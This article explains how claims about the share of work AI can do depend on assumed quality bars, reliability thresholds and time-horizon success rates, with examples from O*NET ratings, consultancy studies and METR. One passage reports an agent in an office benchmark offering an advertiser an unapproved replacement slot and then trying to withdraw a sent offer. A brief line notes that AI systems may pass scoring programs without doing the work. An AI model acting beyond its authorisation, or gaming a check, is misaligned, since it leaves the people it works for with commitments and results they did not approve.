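# How estimates of automatable work depend on the success rate they assume

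## What it means to say that AI can do a task

Economists, consultancies and AI developers publish estimates of how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) can do. They usually break occupations into tasks, judge whether AI can do each one, and report the tasks it can do as a share of all tasks, working hours or wages. Governments need such figures to plan help for displaced workers, and forecasters use them to guess how much money will flow into AI.

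Published estimates of how much work AI can do vary widely. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. EY, another consultancy, found that firms could use AI to remove steps from fewer than 3% of tasks without raising the risk of errors (Gaál, 2026, *Fewer Than 3% of Work Tasks Can Be Simplified With AI*). A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a figure of 11.7% of the US wage bill. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) describes that figure in two ways. In the headline, AI tools "can already perform" the work, but in the summary, they "overlap with skills" behind those wages.

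Some of the difference between the estimates comes from their units, since one measures hours, one tasks and one wages. More of it comes from the rule for deciding which tasks count as ones AI can do. The statement "AI can do X% of tasks" has a definite meaning only if we know how good an output must be and how often AI must meet that standard.

### Tasks, standards and thresholds

The labour economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks (Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*). An estimate that matches AI tools to skills, like the 11.7%, therefore does not directly count completed tasks. Autor also warned that loose and inconsistent definitions of "task" were already causing confusion in the field.

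Much of the research takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,796 short task descriptions, each tied to one occupation. A task is "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. A study that drops the supplemental tasks will therefore get a different percentage from the same judgements. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no O\*NET counterpart. That is about thirteen per occupation, while O\*NET lists about twenty on average. The Stanford lists are more detailed, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the total number of tasks used to calculate the percentage is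 clearly uncertain too.

One O\*NET task covers many separate pieces of work. For example, a clinic may "authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" forty times a day. An AI system's *success rate* on a task is the fraction of its attempts whose output meets a stated standard, called the *quality bar*.

The success rate depends, sometimes heavily, on how good an answer must be to count as a success. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade AI answers to job tasks on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer unedited as minimally sufficient, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that. For the same set of grades, the AI systems succeeded 60% of the time if success required at least a 7, 49.7% if it required at least an 8, and 27% if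 it required a 9.

Two more terms turn success rates into a headline. The *reliability threshold* is the lowest success rate at which a study counts a task as one AI can do, and the *task share* is the fraction of tasks, or of work hours, that the study then counts as automatable. If $p_i(q)$ is the success rate on task $i$ at quality bar $q$, and $\tau$ is the reliability threshold, the task share over $N$ tasks is

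$$S(q,\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[p_i(q) \ge \tau\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a task that reaches the threshold and 0 for a task that falls short. Raising either $q$ or $\tau$ can lower the share and can never raise it.

Many studies don't specify how good or how reliable the AI's work must be. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed to automation when technology can perform a nontrivial part of its core "at sufficient quality and reliability" and cheaply enough that typical employers would cut back human labour. The definition is careful to exclude mere assistance, but it puts no number on "sufficient". Each rater, whether a person or a model, therefore has to assume a threshold without stating it, and two raters may assume different ones.

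### Three percentages

Success rates, task shares and forecasters' probabilities are all written as percentages. A success rate of 80% on drug refills means that AI handles four in five refill requests acceptably. A task share of 80% means that AI reaches a threshold success rate on four in five tasks. If that threshold is 50%, AI could still fail nearly half its attempts at each of those tasks. A probability of 80% by 2030 means that a forecaster is 80% confident an event will have happened by then. If the event is itself a task share, such as "AI can do half of all tasks", the forecast needs a success threshold before anyone can check it.

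The best-known estimate in the field mixes two of these. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could soon fully automate, then extrapolated to the rest of the economy. According to a literature review by the research institute Epoch AI, they found that about half of US employment was at high risk. "High risk" meant a score above 70%, so the estimate is the share of jobs whose probability of automation passes a cutoff, and it doesn't involve a success rate.

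Frey and Osborne estimated a probability of 97% or more that automation was technically possible for each of four categories of work, which include payroll and tax preparation. Combined employment in the four categories grew by 19% over the next seven years, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). That growth is evidence against reading 97% as the share of payroll work that would soon disappear. It is weaker evidence against the estimate itself, because Frey and Osborne did not estimate what firms would do.

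Surveys can blur the quantities further. In a 2018 poll of 203 people at machine-learning conferences, respondents estimated that about 20% of tasks were already automatable and that about 60% would be within ten years, with individual ten-year estimates ranging from 10% to 100%. Epoch AI notes that the survey did not define "automatable" or the percentages. Some of the spread may therefore come from respondents who interpreted the questions differently, rather than from disagreement about AI.

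### Ten tasks, several answers

Suppose an office has ten tasks, and testers have measured an AI system's success rate on each against the same quality bar. The rates are 99, 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55, 40 and 20%, with a mean of 69.4%. Suppose also that the office spends two hours a week on each of the five tasks AI does best and six hours on each of the other five, for a total of 40 hours.

| Reliability threshold | Tasks that qualify | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
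|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 99% | 1 | 10% | 5% |

A newspaper could report any figure in the last two columns, or the 69.4%, as what "AI can do" without miscalculating. A stricter quality standard would also change all these figures. If it lowered every success rate by ten percentage points, the share of tasks would fall from 80% to 70% at the lowest threshold, from 50% to 30% at a threshold of 80%, and from 20% to zero at 95%. The share falls most, proportionally, at the highest thresholds because few tasks exceeded them by much.

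The mean success rate of 69.4% equals the share of tasks that meet a success threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Any mean success rate averages over all thresholds in this way, so it is a poor guide to the share at a particular one. If the mean is 60%, the share of tasks that meet a 95% threshold could be anywhere from zero to 63%.

### What an average of 60% hides

Suppose two AI systems are tested on the same 100 equally long tasks, and each has an average success rate of 60%. The patchy system always succeeds on 60 of the tasks and always fails on the other 40, while the erratic system succeeds 60% of the time on every task. If AI counts as able to do a task when its success rate is at least 50%, the erratic system has a task share of 100% and the patchy system has 60%. If the threshold is 95%, the erratic system's task share falls to zero and the patchy system's stays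 at 60%.

Suppose each task takes a person an hour. With the patchy system, a firm can run trials to learn which 60 tasks are safe, hand those over without checking them, and keep people on the rest, which saves 60% of the hours. The erratic system produces four bad outputs in ten on every task, so trials can't identify any safe tasks, and the firm must either inspect everything or let the errors through. If an inspection takes 15 minutes and a person redoes whatever fails, the expected human time per task is 15 minutes plus 40% of an hour, or 39 minutes, a saving of about a third. If an inspection takes 36 minutes, the firm saves no time.

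Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also criticize the tests that AI developers rely on, because an average success rate does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose running every task several times, estimating a success rate $\hat p_t$ for each task $t$, and averaging $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over tasks. The score is 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task is a coin toss. The patchy system scores 1 and the erratic system 0.04. They add that an erratic system can compensate by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. If its stated confidence separated its good outputs from its bad ones, the firm could inspect only the doubtful cases instead of every output.

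Real systems fall between the two extremes. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (systems that act on their own through email, calendars and files) a simulated day's office work, with 100 tasks and three attempts at each. The best agent, Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of single runs. It passed 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 50% all three times. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, both figures would have been about 68%. If it had had the same chance of passing every task, they would have been about 97% and 32%. Over three attempts, the agent always passed about half the tasks, always failed about a sixth, and had mixed results on the remaining third.

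One task in that middle group had the agent act as a television programming director whose schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. The agent did everything correctly on one attempt. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw an offer the customer had already received. A person reviewing only the successful attempt would have concluded that AI can do this task.

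The 50% figure describes office tasks selected to be difficult for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four AI models had failed while they were building the test. Three successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system with a true success rate of 80% achieves them about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate exceeds 95%, a tester needs 59 consecutive successes.

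Writers also mix up the two readings of an average when they report results. Mertens and colleagues describe their 60% both as a success rate and as the portion of tasks that models "could complete", and MIT Sloan writes in a summary that AI does a minimally sufficient job on "roughly 50% to 75% of text-based tasks". "Success rate" fits the data better. The study had about 12,000 work examples, five models per example and about 60,000 grades, so each model answered each example about once. One answer cannot show how often a model would succeed on the same example if it tried again. The 60% could come from models that reliably succeed on some examples and fail on others, from models that succeed on each example only some of the time, or from a mix of the two.

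### Capability and adoption

Even if an estimate of the share of tasks AI can do states all its assumptions, it describes what AI can do under test conditions, not what firms adopt. Autor gives an example from before modern AI. Nissan used robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where the robots were just as capable but labour was cheap enough that the company hired people instead.

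Checking costs create a similar gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do for less than the human wage from the share whose results a human expert can verify within the budget the task justifies. A task can fall in the first share but not the second, in which case AI does the work cheaply but checking it costs more than the task justifies. EY's figure of under 3% reflects a related worry, that the step a firm is tempted to remove may be the review that catches mistakes. Gaál reports that EY saw a possible need for new checkpoints in 23% of tasks, weighted by employment, and for a redesigned workflow in 24%.

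The AI developer Anthropic has compared exposure scores, which rate from a task's description whether AI could speed it up, with the observed use of its own model, Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, the scores cover 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed use covers 33%. Raters also marked drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude doing them. Its researchers list legal limits, software requirements and human verification among the likely reasons for such gaps. The 33% leaves out work that people do with other companies' models.

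The national survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found workers using generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but within most of those tasks fewer than half of the workers used it. Because people doing very similar work differ in whether they use AI, its capability cannot fully explain who uses it. Nor does using AI show that it succeeded at the task, since a worker who rewrites half of what it produces still counts as a user. Mertens and colleagues also note that their test prompts contained all the information each task required, which a firm would have to find and supply itself.

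The evidence begins with ratings of task descriptions, which are made without running an AI system. It then covers time horizons (the length of task AI can complete at a stated success rate), graded answers, whole projects, company records, and finally surveys and forecasts.

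## Ratings of task descriptions

The oldest and most quoted estimates of automatable work come from people who read job descriptions and judged what a machine could do. More recent studies use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for part of this work. Either way, researchers generally take a list of occupations or tasks, often O\*NET's, and write a rubric for labeling them. Raters label each entry, and the researchers add up the labels, often weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it.

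These studies don't measure a success rate, so their estimates rely on the raters' assumptions about it. Readers can infer those assumptions much more easily from some of the best-known rubrics than from others.

### Whole occupations

Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment is at high risk of automation comes from 70 yes-or-no judgements. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. For each one, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform the tasks, given plenty of data and a precise enough specification. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought all of its tasks were automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

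A statistical model then extended the 70 labels to 702 occupations. It used nine O\*NET ratings of what the work demands, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, to estimate the probability that each occupation is automatable. To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels follow a pattern in the O\*NET ratings, but not that they are right. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that one can judge whether an occupation is automatable only after it has been automated.

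The headline figure also depends on the cut-off of 0.7. Another 19% of employment lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.3 would have given 66%.

Frey and Osborne doubted that robots would soon take over manual work partly because robots tended to be unreliable across small variations in a task that people repeat thousands of times a day. This concern about success rates affected their estimate only through the labellers' general impression of each job. No one wrote down how reliable a machine had to be for a job to be labelled 1 (automatable).

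The model sometimes contradicts the labels it was trained on. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, points out that the labellers marked restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne meant the model to correct labelling mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the model failed. But servers were among the occupations the labellers felt most confident about, so either their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy or the model was badly wrong about an occupation in its training data.

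Scoring whole occupations also hides the variety within them. Arntz and colleagues (2016), whose work Epoch AI reviews, related Frey and Osborne's scores to survey answers from individual workers about their own tasks, so two people with the same job title could get different scores. The high-risk share dropped to 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because few people do work that consists almost entirely of automatable tasks. This figure and Frey and Osborne's 47% cover different countries, but both rest on the same 70 labels, so the drop did not require a lower estimate of what machines can do.

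### Difficulty levels and sliding scales

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used a difficulty cut-off instead. They classed 13 of 39 O\*NET work activities, which are broader than tasks, as exposed to AI. The 13 include getting information, analysing data, scheduling work and documenting information, according to Matuschak's reading notes, *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?* O\*NET also rates how demanding a requirement is in each occupation, on a seven-point scale with worked examples. For manual dexterity, the examples range from screwing in a light bulb to packing oranges into crates as fast as possible to open-heart surgery. For getting information, following a blueprint is at level 2. In their base case, the economists assumed that AI could complete exposed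 activities up to level 4.

This rule implies that AI always does well enough at level 4 and never does at level 5. Real performance is unlikely to change so abruptly, and O\*NET's levels describe how demanding work is for people, which may not match what is hard for a language model. The economists also had no measurements of how often AI completed level 4 work properly.

From these assumptions they estimated that AI could affect about a quarter of US work tasks. They also found at least some exposure in about two-thirds of occupations, the figure Fox Business used in its headline, *Two-thirds of US jobs could be exposed to AI-driven automation*. The second figure is larger because it counts an occupation in full even if only a small portion of its work is exposed, while the first counts only the exposed portion.

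The bank's later estimates depend on how capable and widely used it assumes AI will be. According to eWeek's news article *Goldman Sachs*, the bank estimated that 2.5% of jobs would be at risk if firms only spread their existing uses of AI across the economy, and between 6% and 7% if AI became far more capable and widely integrated.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, replaced the yes-or-no choice with a slider. For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland and asked each to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group. The scale ran from 0 (no potential for automation by generative AI) to 100 (full potential). The survey covered 2,861 tasks, with about 18 usable ratings for each.

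A panel of experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks and changed the scores they disagreed with. For example, workers had given welding 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the experts cut it to 0.05 because a text generator can't physically weld. They raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. The researchers used two language models to arbitrate between the workers' scores and the experts', and another language-model procedure to extend the results to 3,265 tasks in the ILO's international classification of occupations.

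A score in the middle of the slider is ambiguous. A clerk who gives record-keeping a 50 might be unsure, or might believe that AI would get the whole record right half the time, always complete half of the record, or halve the time the task takes. These beliefs imply different success rates and savings, but they all enter the average as 50.

To turn scores into a share of employment, the researchers sorted occupations into groups. An occupation is in the most exposed group if its tasks' average score is at least 0.6 and that average minus one standard deviation is at least 0.5. Thirteen occupations qualify, and they employ 3.3% of the world's workers. Including three less exposed groups brings the total to about a quarter of workers. Web developers, with an average of 0.60, are in the most exposed group, and bank tellers, at 0.58, are in the next one.

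The ILO's index has one advantage over the others because its makers revised it after people had used the technology. The 2023 version relied on an LLM's scores, which were as high as 0.9 for some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes or scheduling appointments. Gmyrek and colleagues now call those scores overly optimistic, because two years of experience showed that many such tasks still took substantial human effort. Scores for clerical work therefore fell even though the models improved. The most likely explanation is that the first ratings assumed AI would be more reliable in offices than it was. Scores for some highly digital occupations, including web developers, rose over the same period.

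### Halving the time a task takes

The most widely used rubric is based on time saved, and it comes closest to an assumption that readers can check. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers that later appeared in *Science*, defined a task as exposed if access to an LLM could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". Raters were told to imagine a worker of average expertise using an LLM that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year.

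The rubric sorts tasks into three main labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** the LLM cannot halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chat interface alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the LLM alone falls short, but one can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time.

Raters used a fourth label for tasks that needed image capabilities, and the researchers merged it with E2.

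Human raters labeled 15% of tasks E1. With E2 tasks included, the exposed share rose to 47%, or 56% when GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, applied a similar rubric. Most of the combined share therefore depends on software that the raters had to imagine, and it includes tasks that a person would still have to finish. In one worked example from the instructions, an allergist's task of prescribing medication gets an E2 because the model can suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, even though a doctor must make the final decision.

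The paper also uses these labels to estimate that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both estimates count each E2 task as half a task. The "half" in the second estimate is a share of an occupation's tasks, not the halving of time that makes a task exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily. They also expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates, so they set it high to compensate.

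### The success rate behind a time saving

A rule about saved time contains a rule about success rates, and a simple model brings it out. Suppose, as with the erratic system earlier, that a worker checks every output and redoes the failures by hand. Let $p$ be the success rate. Let $c$ be the time spent on the attempt and the check, as a fraction of the time the task takes without AI. The expected time, on the same scale, is

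$$T = c + (1 - p).$$

The worker always spends $c$, and also spends the full time the task takes without AI in the fraction $1-p$ of cases in which AI fails, so the saving is $1 - T = p - c$. Halving the time therefore requires $p \ge 0.5 + c$, and saving 10% requires $p \ge 0.1 + c$. The 10% threshold matters because Mertens and colleagues used it to screen the tasks on which they tested AI.

| Time to attempt and check | Success rate needed to halve the time | Success rate needed to save 10% |
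|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 15% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% |
| 40% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | impossible | 70% |

If an AI system's attempt and the checking together take a tenth of the usual time, the system can fail on four attempts in ten and the task still counts as exposed under the 50% rule. Under a 10% rule it can fail on eight in ten. But if checking takes 55% as long as doing the job, a system that succeeds 99% of the time cuts the time by 44%, and the task does not count as exposed under the 50% rule. Checking a legal memo could take that long. Eloundou and colleagues note that the value of LLMs to lawyers depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without going back to the original documents.

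This illustrative model assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch only nine in ten, with a success rate of 60% and $c$ at 10%, then 4% of all outputs contain undetected errors. The expected time also falls from 50% to 46%, because the worker redoes fewer tasks, so missed errors make the task look more exposed. The equal-quality condition should exclude such cases, unless people working alone make about as many mistakes. But a rater working from a one-line task description cannot count the errors that checks miss.

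The required success rate is lower when failed outputs can be repaired in less time than the task usually takes. If a repair takes a fraction $r$ of the usual time, the expected time is $c + (1-p)r$. With $c$ at 10% and $r$ at 60%, halving the time requires a success rate of only about 33%. With $r$ at 40%, the required rate is zero, because checking and repairing every draft takes half the usual time. A task can therefore count as exposed under this rule even if AI never completes it to standard.

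Retrying can also save time if failures are random. A worker who reruns the AI until an output passes takes an expected time of $c/p$, so a 20% success rate halves the time when $c$ is 10%. Retrying doesn't help on tasks where the system fails every time, as with the patchy system in the earlier example.

The E1 label is therefore compatible with almost any success rate, depending on how long checking and repairs take, and the raters estimated neither the rate nor the time. There is some evidence that they had a fairly high rate in mind. When Eloundou and colleagues tried out the rubric themselves, the tasks that met the 50% rule were mostly those where an LLM, or software built on one, could do the core part or nearly all of the task. Such judgements cover what AI can do but not the time needed to check its work.

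### How much depends on the rater

Human raters and GPT-4 gave the E1 label, which marks tasks that a plain chatbot could already speed up, to almost the same share of tasks (15% and 14%), but often to different ones. They agreed on 80.8% of tasks, but two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would agree on about 75%, since both would mark most tasks as not exposed. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks to which the human raters gave it. Agreement was much higher for the wider category of tasks that LLM technology could eventually speed up, which includes imagined software. There, GPT-4 marked about nine in ten of the tasks that people marked.

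Rewording the rubric also lowered the average exposure score that GPT-4 assigned across occupations, from 0.33 to 0.26. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues warn that these raters may misjudge how reliable an LLM is in occupations they don't know. The raters usually did not see which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, covers both a casino cashier handing over banknotes and an online merchant sending a confirmation email.

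Studies also assess different technology. Frey and Osborne found that low-wage jobs were the most automatable and that scientific work was fairly safe because it takes creativity. Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid jobs, and GPT-4 labeled every task of mathematicians E1. AI progressed for a decade between the two studies, so they could both be right about the technology of their day. Epoch AI compared several of these measures and found very little agreement among them.

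### How much depends on the setting

The *Global Automation Atlas* shows how much exposure ratings depend on the assumed workplace. Its rubric requires "sufficient quality and reliability" but sets no numerical threshold. The study used a language model to rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks in 124 countries, changing only the country's name in the instructions. The share of tasks rated as exposed ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of all ratings changed from "exposed" to "not exposed" when the task was set locally instead of in the United States, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

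The technology was the same in each case, but the cases differed in whether a typical employer would have the machinery, digital records and connected systems to use it, and whether it would be cheap enough to replace labour. The ILO gives each task the same score in every country, so its lower figure for low-income countries (11% of employment, against 34% in high-income ones) reflects the jobs people have there. An approach like the one in the *Atlas* would probably lower the figure further, because it also accounts for conditions that make automation less practical within each job.

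The *Atlas* covers every kind of automation, including robots and ordinary software, so its 61.6% figure is not an estimate of what AI alone can do. AI plays a material part in about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and in more than 70% in the richest.

Its four-point scale also allows a direct test of the cut-off, because the same ratings can be counted from different levels. Level 0 means no credible automation, level 1 technology that only assists, level 2 automation of a nontrivial share of the task's core, and level 3 automation of a large share of the core or most of the task. The researchers count levels 2 and 3 as exposed, which gives 41.4% across all countries and tasks. Counting only level 3 gives 7.5%, and counting levels 1 to 3 would give about 65%.

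In 75.1% of cases, a second language model agreed with the first about whether a task was exposed. It placed 95% of tasks within one level of the original rating, but a one-level difference can change whether a task counts as exposed. The researchers add that agreement between models may reflect shared errors. The same caution applies to the ILO's two arbitrating models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.96.

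### Exposure reported as automation

Most researchers who built these measures never claimed to count the tasks that AI can do alone. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". They add that AI can't necessarily fully automate the tasks of a highly exposed occupation. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their shares as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect if everyone adopted it. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

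Some evidence supports this defence. Exposure is meant to indicate where a technology will matter, and the ratings do help predict this. In the *Global Automation Atlas*, adding country-specific scores improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 European countries, compared with a model that used fixed scores and a measure of readiness. Activities that the *Atlas* rates as open to automated drafting and summarising also make up a larger share of work-related ChatGPT use, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. None of the changes of cut-off above would reorder the tasks, so the ranking can be useful even when the level is uncertain.

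However, the defence does not specify a success rate. Whether AI halves the time a task takes depends on how often it fails, so a rater who applies the time rule is also judging reliability, whatever the label is called. EY is unusual in rating the risk of errors separately.

Users of the figures have often dropped the caveat. The American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market* states that, according to the 2023 Goldman Sachs study, AI "could replace about 25 percent of current occupational tasks" and about 7% of jobs. The 2023 study described work as "exposed" to labour-saving automation, but the bank's later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* states that AI "could ultimately automate around 25% of labor tasks" in advanced economies, presenting an assumption about difficulty levels as a finding about what AI can do. Forecasts of economic growth, including one by the economist Daron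 Acemoglu, have also used exposure scores.

Researchers in the field also misdescribe what these scores measure. The ILO paper, which is careful about its own scores, describes the results of Eloundou and colleagues as "synthetic automation scores for the US market", although those results were based on time saved. The American Action Forum, in criticising Frey and Osborne, reports the 94% for restaurant servers as the chance of the job "going away", but the model estimated the probability that the job is automatable. Frey and Osborne had encouraged that reading by suggesting, a few pages before their disclaimer, that the probabilities be treated as a rough timeline, in which the highest-scoring occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

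## Time horizons and the success rate they are quoted at

Time horizons are measured by running AI systems on tasks and counting how often they succeed, so a success rate is part of the measurement, whereas someone rating a task description has to imagine how often AI would succeed. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its chart of horizons over time is among the most widely quoted evidence of AI progress, and several forecasts of automation build on it.

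A horizon of two hours at 50% means that METR expects an AI system to succeed on half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The hours measure difficulty in human working time, not how long the system can work alone, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon means very little without its success rate. The same test results give Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only a little over one hour at 80%.

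### From timed people to a success curve

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. The test suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

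METR first times people on the tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead. The testers start without prior context, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an employee who already knows the codebase would probably finish a "two-hour" task sooner.

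Next, the AI system attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the system found a way to pass without doing the work. An attempt therefore has to meet only the standard that the program checks. METR found in follow-up work that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the output as a whole, so a stricter standard would give shorter horizons.

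METR then fits a curve for each system that relates its success rate $p$ to the task length $t$. It uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$, and it is simplest to write in terms of the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

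When the task length equals $h$, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% success rate. A larger $\beta$ means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at any other success rate, solve for $t$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A system with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could always pass the same half of them, or it could pass each one about half the time. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

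Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If attempts succeeded independently at the rate the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the failure that a horizon averages over therefore comes from systems consistently failing particular tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at five success rates

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart, at 11 hours 59 minutes. A slope of about 0.6 fits both that figure and the model's 80% horizon of a little over an hour. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Putting the 50% horizon and the slope into the formula gives the model's horizon at any success rate.

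| Success rate | Horizon from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80% success. The other horizons in the table are what its curve implies, and those at 99% should not be taken literally. The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 fails about one in fifty tasks that take a person one minute. That prediction depends on the shape METR chose for the curve and on a small number of failures on easy tasks.

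A METR research note from March 2026 shows how much a few failures on easy tasks can affect time horizon estimates. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, but a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. The fitting procedure can accommodate these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

To test this, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Applying the formula to these two new horizons gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes, more than ten times the 20 seconds in the table. The 20-second figure therefore mostly reflects how the model handled a few easy tasks, and perhaps some faults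 in scoring them.

Fitting a different family of curves would change the time horizon further. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" and says it does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also tries an exponential decay, in which each extra minute a task takes a human multiplies the success rate by the same factor. On the puzzles, however, both curves rank AI systems in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size.

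The two curves diverge at high success rates. An exponential curve through Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours would put its 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, thirty times the logistic figure. It would also put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, well above what METR's data support, so it does not describe Opus 4.6 better. Still, the 99% figure depends largely on which curve one picks.

### Why the headline rate is 50%

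The 50% horizon avoids most of this trouble. When $p$ is one half, the term $(1/p - 1)$ equals 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the slope drops out of the formula. At any other rate the slope matters, and it matters more the further the rate is from 50%. In logarithms,

$$\ln t_p = \ln h - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor that multiplies $1/\beta$ is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%. So an error in the slope that changes the 80% horizon by a factor of two changes the 99% horizon by a factor of about ten. A broken task also distorts the estimate less near the middle of the curve, where it predicts many failures, than near the top, where it predicts almost none.

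These reasons concern measurement, not what an employer would accept. In a note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR writes that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate shorter tasks to AI, and that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The note describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

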